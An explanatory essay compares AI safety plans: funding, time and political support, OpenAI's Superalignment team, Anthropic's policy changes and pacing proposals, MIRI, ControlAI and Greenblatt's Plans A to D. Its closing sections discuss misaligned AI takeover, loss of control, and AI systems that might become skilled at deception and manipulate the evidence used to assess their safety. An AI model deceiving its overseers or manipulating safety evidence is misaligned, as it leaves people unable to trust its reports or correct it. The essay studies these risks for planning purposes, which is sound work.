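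The large technology companies are spending far more on data centres and equipment than AI safety is expected to receive in funding. According to Fortune's October 2026 article "Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...", Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together that is up to $740 billion, or 400 times the expected safety funding.

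### Why 400 to 1 is not the shortfall

Technology companies' capital spending doesn't directly affect the shortfall for AI safety. If the couple's neighbours spent $240,000 on an extension, 400 times the couple's fence budget, the fence would still cost the same. The companies' spending does matter indirectly, because more data centres let them build more capable models sooner, which may make the safety work harder and leave less time for it.

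Nobody knows what means AI safety requires, mainly because nobody knows how hard alignment is. *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023), by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argued that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) allowed that existing techniques might be largely sufficient, that the problem might yield to a major scientific effort, and that it might be essentially unsolvable.

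People who work on these risks disagree almost as widely. In February 2026, 59 people at an invitation-only meeting of leaders in the field estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25%, the middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. The question covered every cause, so the answers measure the difficulty of alignment only loosely. A broader group would probably have given lower answers, because the organisers invited people already worried about such risks.

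Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, has described the possible difficulty of alignment on a scale that runs from trivial, through building the steam engine and the Apollo moon programme, to impossible. Apollo at least has a price. The Planetary Society, a space advocacy group, puts it at about $257 billion in 2020 dollars, which comes to roughly $20 billion a year. The $1 billion in the first row below is invented:

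| How hard alignment proves | Required per year | Available in 2026 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing techniques nearly suffice | $1 billion | $1.85 billion | −$0.85 billion |
| As hard as Apollo | $20 billion | $1.85 billion | $18.15 billion |
| Impossible with present methods | No amount is enough | $1.85 billion | No figure |

Nothing suggests that alignment would cost the same as a moon landing. But the plan's ends, ways and means are the same in every row, and the result ranges from a surplus to a gap almost ten times the budget. Averaging the rows would not help. If the first two were equally likely, the average requirement would be $10.5 billion, far more than needed in one case and about half of what is needed in the other. Adding slack worked well for generals who were unsure by ten units, but here it would mean multiplying the budget by eleven, and that would still not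 cover the last row.

A planner can instead spend some of the means on finding out what the requirement is. Coefficient Giving has granted $160 million, its largest AI safety grant, to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution will use the money to make progress towards "higher-confidence alignment" or to find evidence of why alignment is hard. Either result would narrow the range of possible requirements, although the failure of one alignment method doesn't prove that every other method would fail.

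The grant also shows why a single dollar figure can mislead. About a third of it, $52 million, depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. Many people at the February meeting thought a shortage of talent, not funding, was holding the field back, and extra money can't quickly replace an experienced researcher. Coefficient Giving says the main limit on its impact is its own staff's time, and by one estimate only 30 to 60 people worldwide decide on AI safety grants.

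### Time and political support

Time is the hardest means for planners to add. METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take skilled humans. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR reported in November 2026 that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. It had been about an hour in March 2025 and had since reached up to 27 hours for public models.

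At that rate, the length of the tasks models can complete grows tenfold in a year. Suppose a new safety organisation needs two years to hire people and produce its first useful results. By then, if the trend continued, models would be completing tasks of about 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work, and methods tested on today's models might not work on them. This is why Coefficient Giving values money given now above money given in two years. But METR's tasks are largely software work, and a long task isn't necessarily a dangerous one, so the trend doesn't give a deadline for safety work. Capable models may also add to the means available by doing safety research themselves.

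Forecasts of AI that could do most jobs give a rough deadline. At the February meeting, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy by 2033. The middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036, five to ten years away. If alignment needed ten years of work that nobody could speed up, the shortfall would be between zero and five years.

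Political support is another means. It may matter more than money for gaining time, because only governments can make every developer in a country slow down. Political support has grown quickly in the United States. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious bills on frontier AI (the most capable models) in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One was still a discussion draft, and all three remain hoped-for means until Congress passes them and the president signs them.

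Campaign money has shifted too. Leading the Future, a campaign group opposed to AI regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that the group had received no new donations in the latest quarter, while groups favouring AI safety had become a major source of funds. But widespread support can still be weak. In the Yale Youth Poll that spring, before the autumn election campaign, voters ranked AI near the bottom of 30 issues.

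### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI's Superalignment team had an unusually clear end, way and means. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. Its end was to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, by July 2027. Its way was to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then run it at large scale. Its means included 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

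In December 2023 the team published an experiment on whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger system, as people would have to do with a superintelligence. They trained GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, on answers from a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2. On language tasks GPT-4 often performed at about the level of GPT-3.5, well above its supervisor but below its own full ability. The result was promising, but the experiment used a weaker model as a stand-in for people and GPT-4 as a stand-in for a superintelligence.

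Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months. Leike wrote that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. About half a dozen unnamed people told Fortune that month that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for more processors and that its share had never come close to 20%. By August, nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term safety of highly capable AI had left, a former researcher told Goldman (2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*).

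The 20% was a means the team could only hope for, even though the processors belonged to its own company. The team's leaders couldn't assign processors to themselves, and other teams wanted them for products. The promise was also vague about how much the team would get each year. It covered only the computing power secured by July 2023, so even if delivered in full, it would have been a shrinking share of the total as the company grew.

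OpenAI had not shown that the job required 20%, so the full amount might have been too little or more than enough. The outcome is also weak evidence about how hard alignment is, because the team had less than a quarter of its planned time. Alignment research continued elsewhere in OpenAI, and Leike later led similar work at Anthropic.

### Independent reviews of developers' plans

Outsiders now grade developers' stated plans. In the latest broad review, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, a panel of experts assessed nine companies. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), the index used 37 indicators in six areas. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with Cs, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

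The grades were much worse for existential safety, which covers preparations for extreme risks such as loss of control. Two companies got a D+, one got a D and six got an F. In the previous edition, from December 2025, no company scored above a D in this area, and The Independent quoted its finding that none had "a credible plan for preventing catastrophic misuse or loss of control".

The top grades rose slightly while some companies were withdrawing promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Such a commitment is one of the few ways a company can gain time without waiting for a government, though a company that pauses alone may fall behind.

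The Future of Life Institute isn't neutral, because it campaigns for stricter limits on AI and organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, but outside experts assign the grades. The existential safety grade rests on only four indicators, and reviewers can't give a company credit for preparations it keeps secret. A low grade is good evidence that a company hasn't shown how it would keep control of a much more capable system. It doesn't show how many more researchers or years the company would need, because the reviewers don't know that either.

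## Which remedy AI safety plans choose

People who write AI safety plans can't calculate their shortfall, because nobody knows what making AI safe requires. Most still think they have one, and they have chosen different remedies.

Readers can seldom identify the remedy from a plan alone. A company that promises only to secure its own models may have dropped a larger promise or never made one. The sorting rule is therefore to compare each plan with its authors' earlier plan or, if they had none, with what they say they would do given ample resources, and to record which of the ends, ways and means changed. Authors who change nothing but admit to a gap are accepting the risk. The record should also include whether the authors already have the means or only hope to get them, and what they expect rivals to do, because a rival's response can undo any remedy.

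The rule needs a fixed end, since the same measure can be seen as an end, a way or a means. A worldwide halt to AI development is an end for the lobbyists who work for it. It is also a way to prevent a catastrophe, and it provides time, which is a means. Yarger's question, "in order to do what?", resolves most of this ambiguity, because hardly anyone wants a halt for its own sake. In nearly all of these plans, the end is to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe. Authors scale that end back when they stop trying to prevent some catastrophes or accept a lower standard of prevention.

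### Asking for more time

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work, has changed its way several times. MIRI (2024) said in a strategy update that it spent roughly 2006 to 2012 building communities of people concerned about existential risk. It turned to theoretical research in 2013 and to more engineering-heavy alignment research in 2017. In 2024 it made policy and public communication its top priority.

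According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the institute changed its objective because it had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop frontier AI development for a very long time. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba (2024) wrote that the new objective was to convince the major powers to shut down that development worldwide, and that nothing less would save humanity.

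Money doesn't explain the change. At the end of 2024, MIRI had just over two years of reserves, more than it usually had when it raised funds, so it skipped the formal fundraiser it had planned (MIRI, 2024). Those reserves gave MIRI the means to campaign for a halt through writing and persuasion, but a halt also needs the consent of the United States, China and other governments, which MIRI could only hope to get.

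ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* also asks for a great deal. Its remedy is to add means, above all legal authority and time. Its authors had no earlier joint plan to compare it with, so the comparison has to be with what they would do given ample resources, which is roughly what the plan describes. It starts from the conditions they think humanity must meet to avoid extinction, then proposes policies to enforce them. Once the 20-year block on superintelligence was in place, governments would build international institutions that could survive rivalry between states, and then develop a science of AI that people can control.

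The group's later plan keeps the end but changes how it hopes to get that authority. Under ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan*, citizens and organisations in each country press their own lawmakers to act. Some countries would ban superintelligence at home first and then build pressure for a treaty. *Designing the DIP* dismisses existing plans as partial, secretive, slow and undemocratic. But the new plan depends on two hoped-for means, volunteers who join in and governments that then listen to them.

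Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked for much less time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough, and that companies also had to improve their models more slowly so that prevention could keep up.

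Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now thinks another year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. The plan keeps the same end and way but adds time.

He proposed that each company give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, but evaluators only make a slowdown easier to verify. The two steps that would add time depend on other companies and governments, and some forms of coordination between companies face legal obstacles.

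In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He outlined a law that would, among other things, make companies wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, and recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait and postponed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks.

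Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thought the voluntary wait hopelessly short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumed for the sake of argument that six more generations of Anthropic's models would separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. The effect of the waits is then easy to work out:

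| Wait per generation | Total over six generations |
|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's voluntary wait) | 84 days |
| 60 days (shortest proposed legal wait) | 360 days |
| 90 days (longest proposed legal wait) | 540 days |

Amodei wanted an extra year or two. The legal wait would provide about a year to a year and a half, and the voluntary one less than three months. These totals are generous, because researchers could keep using the previous model to improve the next one during each wait. Amodei's plan therefore relies on hope for most of the time it needs.

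Anthropic was also moving more than 100 staff to safety work, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. They included some of the most senior people who had been making its models more capable, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Reallocation usually moves a shortfall somewhere else. Here it takes people away from capability work, which makes safety harder, so the shortfall there is part of the benefit.

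### Promising less

In February 2026, seven months before Amodei's first essay on pacing, Anthropic reduced the commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Earlier versions committed the company to keeping the risk from its models at an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

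When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) explained that tests often couldn't show whether a model was dangerous enough to require stricter safeguards, which weakened the case for asking others to act. The federal government had done little about AI safety, and one company alone might be unable to provide some of the later safeguards. For example, RAND had described a level of security meant to stop the most capable state hackers and judged it "currently not possible".

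Anthropic could have defined the later safeguards so loosely that compliance would have been easy. That would have lowered the standard while formally keeping the promise. The company rejected this option because it would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Instead, it openly reduced what it had promised.

Anthropic would probably say that its end hasn't changed. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the total risk from all developers is what matters to society. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. On this view, holding back alone was a bad way to pursue that end.

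The argument may be right, but it explains why Anthropic reduced the commitment and gives no reason to regard it as unchanged. The company once committed to keeping the risk from its own models at an acceptable level. It now commits mainly to publishing goals and reporting on its progress, and calls the goals public targets instead of hard commitments. So under the policy, Anthropic promises to achieve a smaller end and leaves the larger one to the industry.

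It also accepts part of the risk, more carefully than most governments do. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months and disclose in it when a model poses a significant risk, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. If the company goes ahead largely because others would create the danger anyway, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must approve the report. The risk therefore has an owner and a review date, but the owner is the company that profits from going ahead, and most of the people who would suffer from a mistake have no part in the decision.

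Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. A personal post defending the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI governance research centre, preferred honesty about constraints to promises that Anthropic wouldn't keep, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

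Part of the old commitment survives, with conditions. If Anthropic has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all such competitors have contained the risk, it will delay until it can match them. Churchill's shipbuilding promise also depended on what a rival did, but Anthropic offers to match restraint. Because the matching promise requires strong evidence about all such competitors, a single secretive one would be enough to prevent it from taking effect.

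In Google DeepMind's plan, Krakovna, Varma and colleagues (2025) also cover less than they think a full solution would. They identify four kinds of severe risk: people misusing AI, AI being misaligned, AI making mistakes that nobody intended, and harm arising from interactions among many people, companies and AI systems. They concentrate on technical approaches to the first two. Compared with the full list of risks, this is a narrower end, and the company can pursue much of it with its own staff and computers.

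### Choosing another way

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) was a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They rejected both a voluntary moratorium and an American crash programme to build superintelligence first. They argued that countries could instead deter each other through what they called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". A state that tried to dominate the world through AI would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or even by bombing its data centres. The three also wanted to keep advanced chips and models away from terrorists, and to make the United States less dependent on chips from Taiwan.

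The deterrence plan addresses the imbalance by changing the way. It needs much less trust than a moratorium because each state relies on its own hackers and missiles. Major governments already have those means, though the plan's three authors do not. The plan gives more weight to the opponent than most do, since it works only if rivals are watching and willing to act.

Threatening to bomb a rival's data centres shares some weaknesses with Eisenhower's New Look. The threat might deter an obvious bid for superintelligence, but AI also advances through many small improvements, and it isn't clear which one would justify an attack. A government could have to choose between starting a war and doing nothing. A rival might also respond by hiding its data centres or spreading its computing among many sites, and the threat would then require more resources.

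In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor favour a different way, resilience, which means improving society's ability to absorb harm. For example, better defences against cyberattacks would help whether or not the attacker used AI. They oppose policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions are slow to adopt inventions.

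Resilience can draw on existing institutions, such as regulators and security teams, although many would need more money and expertise. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry less about losing a race, because inventing a more capable model first matters less if the benefits depend on how well a country uses AI.

### A plan for each level of support

Most authors write one plan and hope for the means it needs. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, prepared for several possibilities. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, began with the political support available and asked what people could do with it:

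| Plan | Support | Time or resources for safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government secures a lead | 1 to 3 years |
| C | A leading company is willing to spend its lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company | Limited computing power |

The rule is easy to apply here because Plan A shows what Greenblatt would do given ample resources. The time available falls from 120 months under Plan A to between 2 and 9 months under Plan C. The end stays the same, but the way changes. Under Plan A, the world develops AI slowly and keeps control while it invests heavily in safety. Under Plan C, the company hurries towards a handoff, the point at which people let AI systems take over the work, and Greenblatt accepts that the result may be "janky". As the means shrink, he relies more on a riskier way and accepts more of the risk.

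Plans A and B rely on hoped-for means because they depend on governments. Plan D comes closest to using means that safety researchers might already have. Having a set of plans like this protects against acting as if hoped-for means already existed. A team that has prepared only for ten years of international cooperation may have nothing useful to do if it gets a few computers and a few months.

*Introducing Plan A* presents a separate 2026 scenario with a similar name. It runs year by year to 2040. In it, the United States makes only good choices, while other countries behave as they normally would and sometimes try to thwart it. The political means are almost entirely hoped for. But the scenario is partly meant to give people a standard for judging other proposals. Someone who hears a politician propose a ban on data centres, for example, can ask whether that politician has an equally complete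 idea of where the policy leads.

The *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* is the clearest case of accepting the risk. It describes how to use a limited safety budget well, but concedes that the budget is too small to make AI safe. It even allows that the most likely outcome is a takeover by misaligned AI. The plan would still go ahead in some dangerous situations, because waiting would expose people to greater dangers from elsewhere. The *Distillation* expects what happens in practice to be much less reasonable than the plan.

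### The results side by side

Leaving out the two 2026 scenarios, eight plans remain:

| Plan | Compared with | What changed | Means | Expectation of rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2024 | Its earlier technical research | Ways | Campaign in hand; halt hoped for | Major powers can agree to stop |
| *A Narrow Path* and the Direct Institutional Plan | What ControlAI would do given ample resources | Means; later, the way of getting them | Hoped for | Countries will follow those that act first |
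| *Superintelligence Strategy* | A moratorium or an American monopoly | Ways | In hand for major governments | Hostile, watchful and possible to deter |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Its full list of risks | Ends | Mostly in hand | Largely left aside |
| Greenblatt's Plans A to D | Plan A | Ways, with more accepted risk | From hoped for (A) to nearly in hand (D) | From cooperative (A) to competing (C and D) |
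| Anthropic's policy, 2026 | Its earlier policy | Ends, with some accepted risk | In hand for its own plans; hoped for across the industry | Some will not hold back |
| Amodei's pacing plan, 2026 | His earlier position | Means | Evaluators and staff in hand; most of the time hoped for | Companies in democracies can coordinate; authoritarian states must stay behind |
| *AI as Normal Technology* | Keeping powerful AI in few hands | Ways | Partly in hand | Being first matters less than using AI well |

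Several of these entries could reasonably be classified differently. MIRI and Amodei both want more time, but MIRI's remedy is listed under ways and Amodei's under means. The companies in Amodei's plan would use the time for alignment work they were already doing, so the time adds means to an existing way. MIRI moved its own effort from research to persuasion, and a halt would directly prevent the catastrophe for as long as it lasted. But MIRI also hopes that a long halt would let the world find a realistic path forward, and anyone who gives that hope more weight could list its remedy under means.

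Google DeepMind's entry is even less certain. A technical paper has to leave something out, and one company's engineers can do little about harms from a whole society's use of AI. They may have assumed that governments would deal with those harms. Like the government that left its third region to a neighbour, Google DeepMind has narrowed only its own end. Whether the omission matters depends on whether somebody else has the means to address the other two kinds of risk.

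*AI as Normal Technology* fits the rule worst. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with MIRI mainly about how much the job requires. If they are right that AI will spread slowly and stay under ordinary forms of control, most of the shortfall never existed. But lowering the estimate of what the job requires isn't a remedy, and it helps only if the lower estimate is right. Resilience is useful whether or not that estimate is right, though it would do little against an AI that had permanently escaped human control.

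### AI systems as safety researchers

Greenblatt's handoff depends on AI doing safety work, which OpenAI's Superalignment team also planned for in 2023. Google DeepMind's plan allows for it too, because AI-driven research could move too quickly for people to notice and fix new problems without help. Using AI for safety work could be a new way or added means, depending on what people let the AI do.

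The same AI model could add to a safety plan's means and also give the plan a new way. If it writes code, runs experiments or searches for faults under the direction of human researchers, it adds means, and a planner could measure its contribution in hours of researchers' work. If people let it judge whether a more capable model is safe, the plan has a new way, because it relies on the new causal claim that the model's judgement is trustworthy.

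The case for using AI in safety work is strong. A company can run another copy of a model as soon as it has the computers, which is much faster than finding another experienced researcher. Models also become more helpful as they improve, so safety research might keep up with the systems it studies. AI already does some of this work. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems in 2026, and Parekh notes that its models found many of them.

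Security problems suit this approach because an engineer can often confirm one quickly. Suppose ten researchers spend all their time checking an AI's work, and the AI can produce as much as they like. The amount they can approve depends on how long checking takes compared with doing the work themselves:

| Time to check, as a share of the time to do the work | Most that ten researchers can approve |
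|---|---|
| 5% | The work of 200 researchers |
| 20% | The work of 50 researchers |
| 50% | The work of 20 researchers |
| 100% | The work of 10 researchers |

AI can multiply the means twentyfold when its work is quick to check, but AI adds nothing when checking takes as long as doing the work, however many copies the company runs. Checking an argument that a future system will never turn against people may be closer to the second case than finding a faulty line of code is. Researchers could approve more work by checking less, but they would then be accepting a risk they hadn't measured.

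The main objection is that the plan relies on the same systems whose trustworthiness is in doubt. If people don't know whether an AI is trustworthy, they can't find out just by asking it. The couple might learn a lot by letting their dog look for gaps in the fence, and the dog might be better at it than they are, but they would be unwise to stop looking because it hadn't found one.

Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that AI systems might one day do much of the research behind its risk assessments, and that they might by then be skilled at deception. It therefore recommends very high standards of evidence, including careful study of whether AI systems have manipulated that evidence.

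Using more AI reviewers may not help much. Suppose three human reviewers each miss one flaw in ten, and their mistakes are independent. Together they miss only one flaw in a thousand. If the reviewers are three copies of one model and all overlook the same things, together they still miss one in ten. The same problem weakened the army's shared reserve when every region needed more troops at once.

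AI labour can also increase the amount of safety work needed. The Straits Times cited a METR finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. A company that uses the same model for safety research and for building its successor increases both its safety effort and the work that effort must handle. Under the contest formula, its chance of success improves only if safety effort grows proportionately more.

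Anthropic's 14-day wait is a small attempt to give safety work a head start. During the two weeks, researchers can use a new model for safety and security, but not to make future models more capable. Two weeks is short, and nobody has shown that it is long enough to matter. The principle is still sound, because it is one of the few ways to add to the means of safety researchers without adding to those of capabilities researchers at the same time.

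Using AI-assisted research to add means is sensible wherever people can easily check the results. Using it to replace human judgement about whether a system is safe is a new and largely untested way, and a planner who counts that use as extra researchers will underestimate the shortfall.

### Companies and outside groups

All eight plans still aim to prevent a catastrophe. In two of them, a company narrows the end it undertakes to achieve itself. Groups outside the companies keep the broad end and either look for another way to achieve it or ask for means that only governments can supply. Amodei's plan doesn't fit this pattern neatly, because he heads a company but asks governments for time, much as campaigners do.

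The pattern may come from what each side controls. A company can order its staff to test a model, and may face lawsuits or embarrassment if it breaks a promise, so it has reason to promise only what it can deliver. A campaign group controls almost nothing that directly affects the outcome, and it would gain little by asking governments for half of what it thinks necessary. Even its campaigning can be limited. A MIRI staff member told Roko in an online forum that MIRI's charitable status restricts its work in Washington.

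Commercial interest could produce the same pattern, because weaker promises leave a company freer to sell its products. It could also explain an appeal for a slowdown, because a company in the lead may lose little if everyone slows down together. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed slowing down. Amodei described coordination as a way to gain time without sacrificing commercial advantage.

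Anthropic voluntarily postponed its own model without waiting for competitors, which is some evidence against a purely commercial explanation. The delay may not have cost investors much, though, since the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. Anthropic also faced mounting criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been its closest allies, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

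Beliefs about how hard the problem is probably matter at least as much as money. MIRI doubts that anyone can solve alignment in time, so it sees more research as futile and a halt as necessary. Amodei thinks careful companies can make the risks very small, so he sees a modest delay as useful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argued that Anthropic's strategy makes sense only on that assumption. People who share Amodei's view are also more likely to take a job at an AI company, while people who share MIRI's are more likely to campaign against one. These beliefs could therefore explain both where people work and which remedy they choose.

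Political conditions also changed during the period. In February 2026, Anthropic reduced its stated end, citing a climate hostile to regulation as one reason for promising less. By November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was proposing detailed legislation, and the company was delaying a model even though its policy didn't clearly require it to. Amodei described the voluntary steps as experiments, so the company can also end them.

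The eight plans are a small sample, hand-picked to include different approaches. Both plans that narrow their ends are among the three written by companies or their leaders, but that would happen by chance about 11% of the time. This figure also treats the three plans as independent, although two of them come from Anthropic. If Google DeepMind's choice of risks was only a division of labour, the only evidence that companies narrow their ends is one policy at one company.
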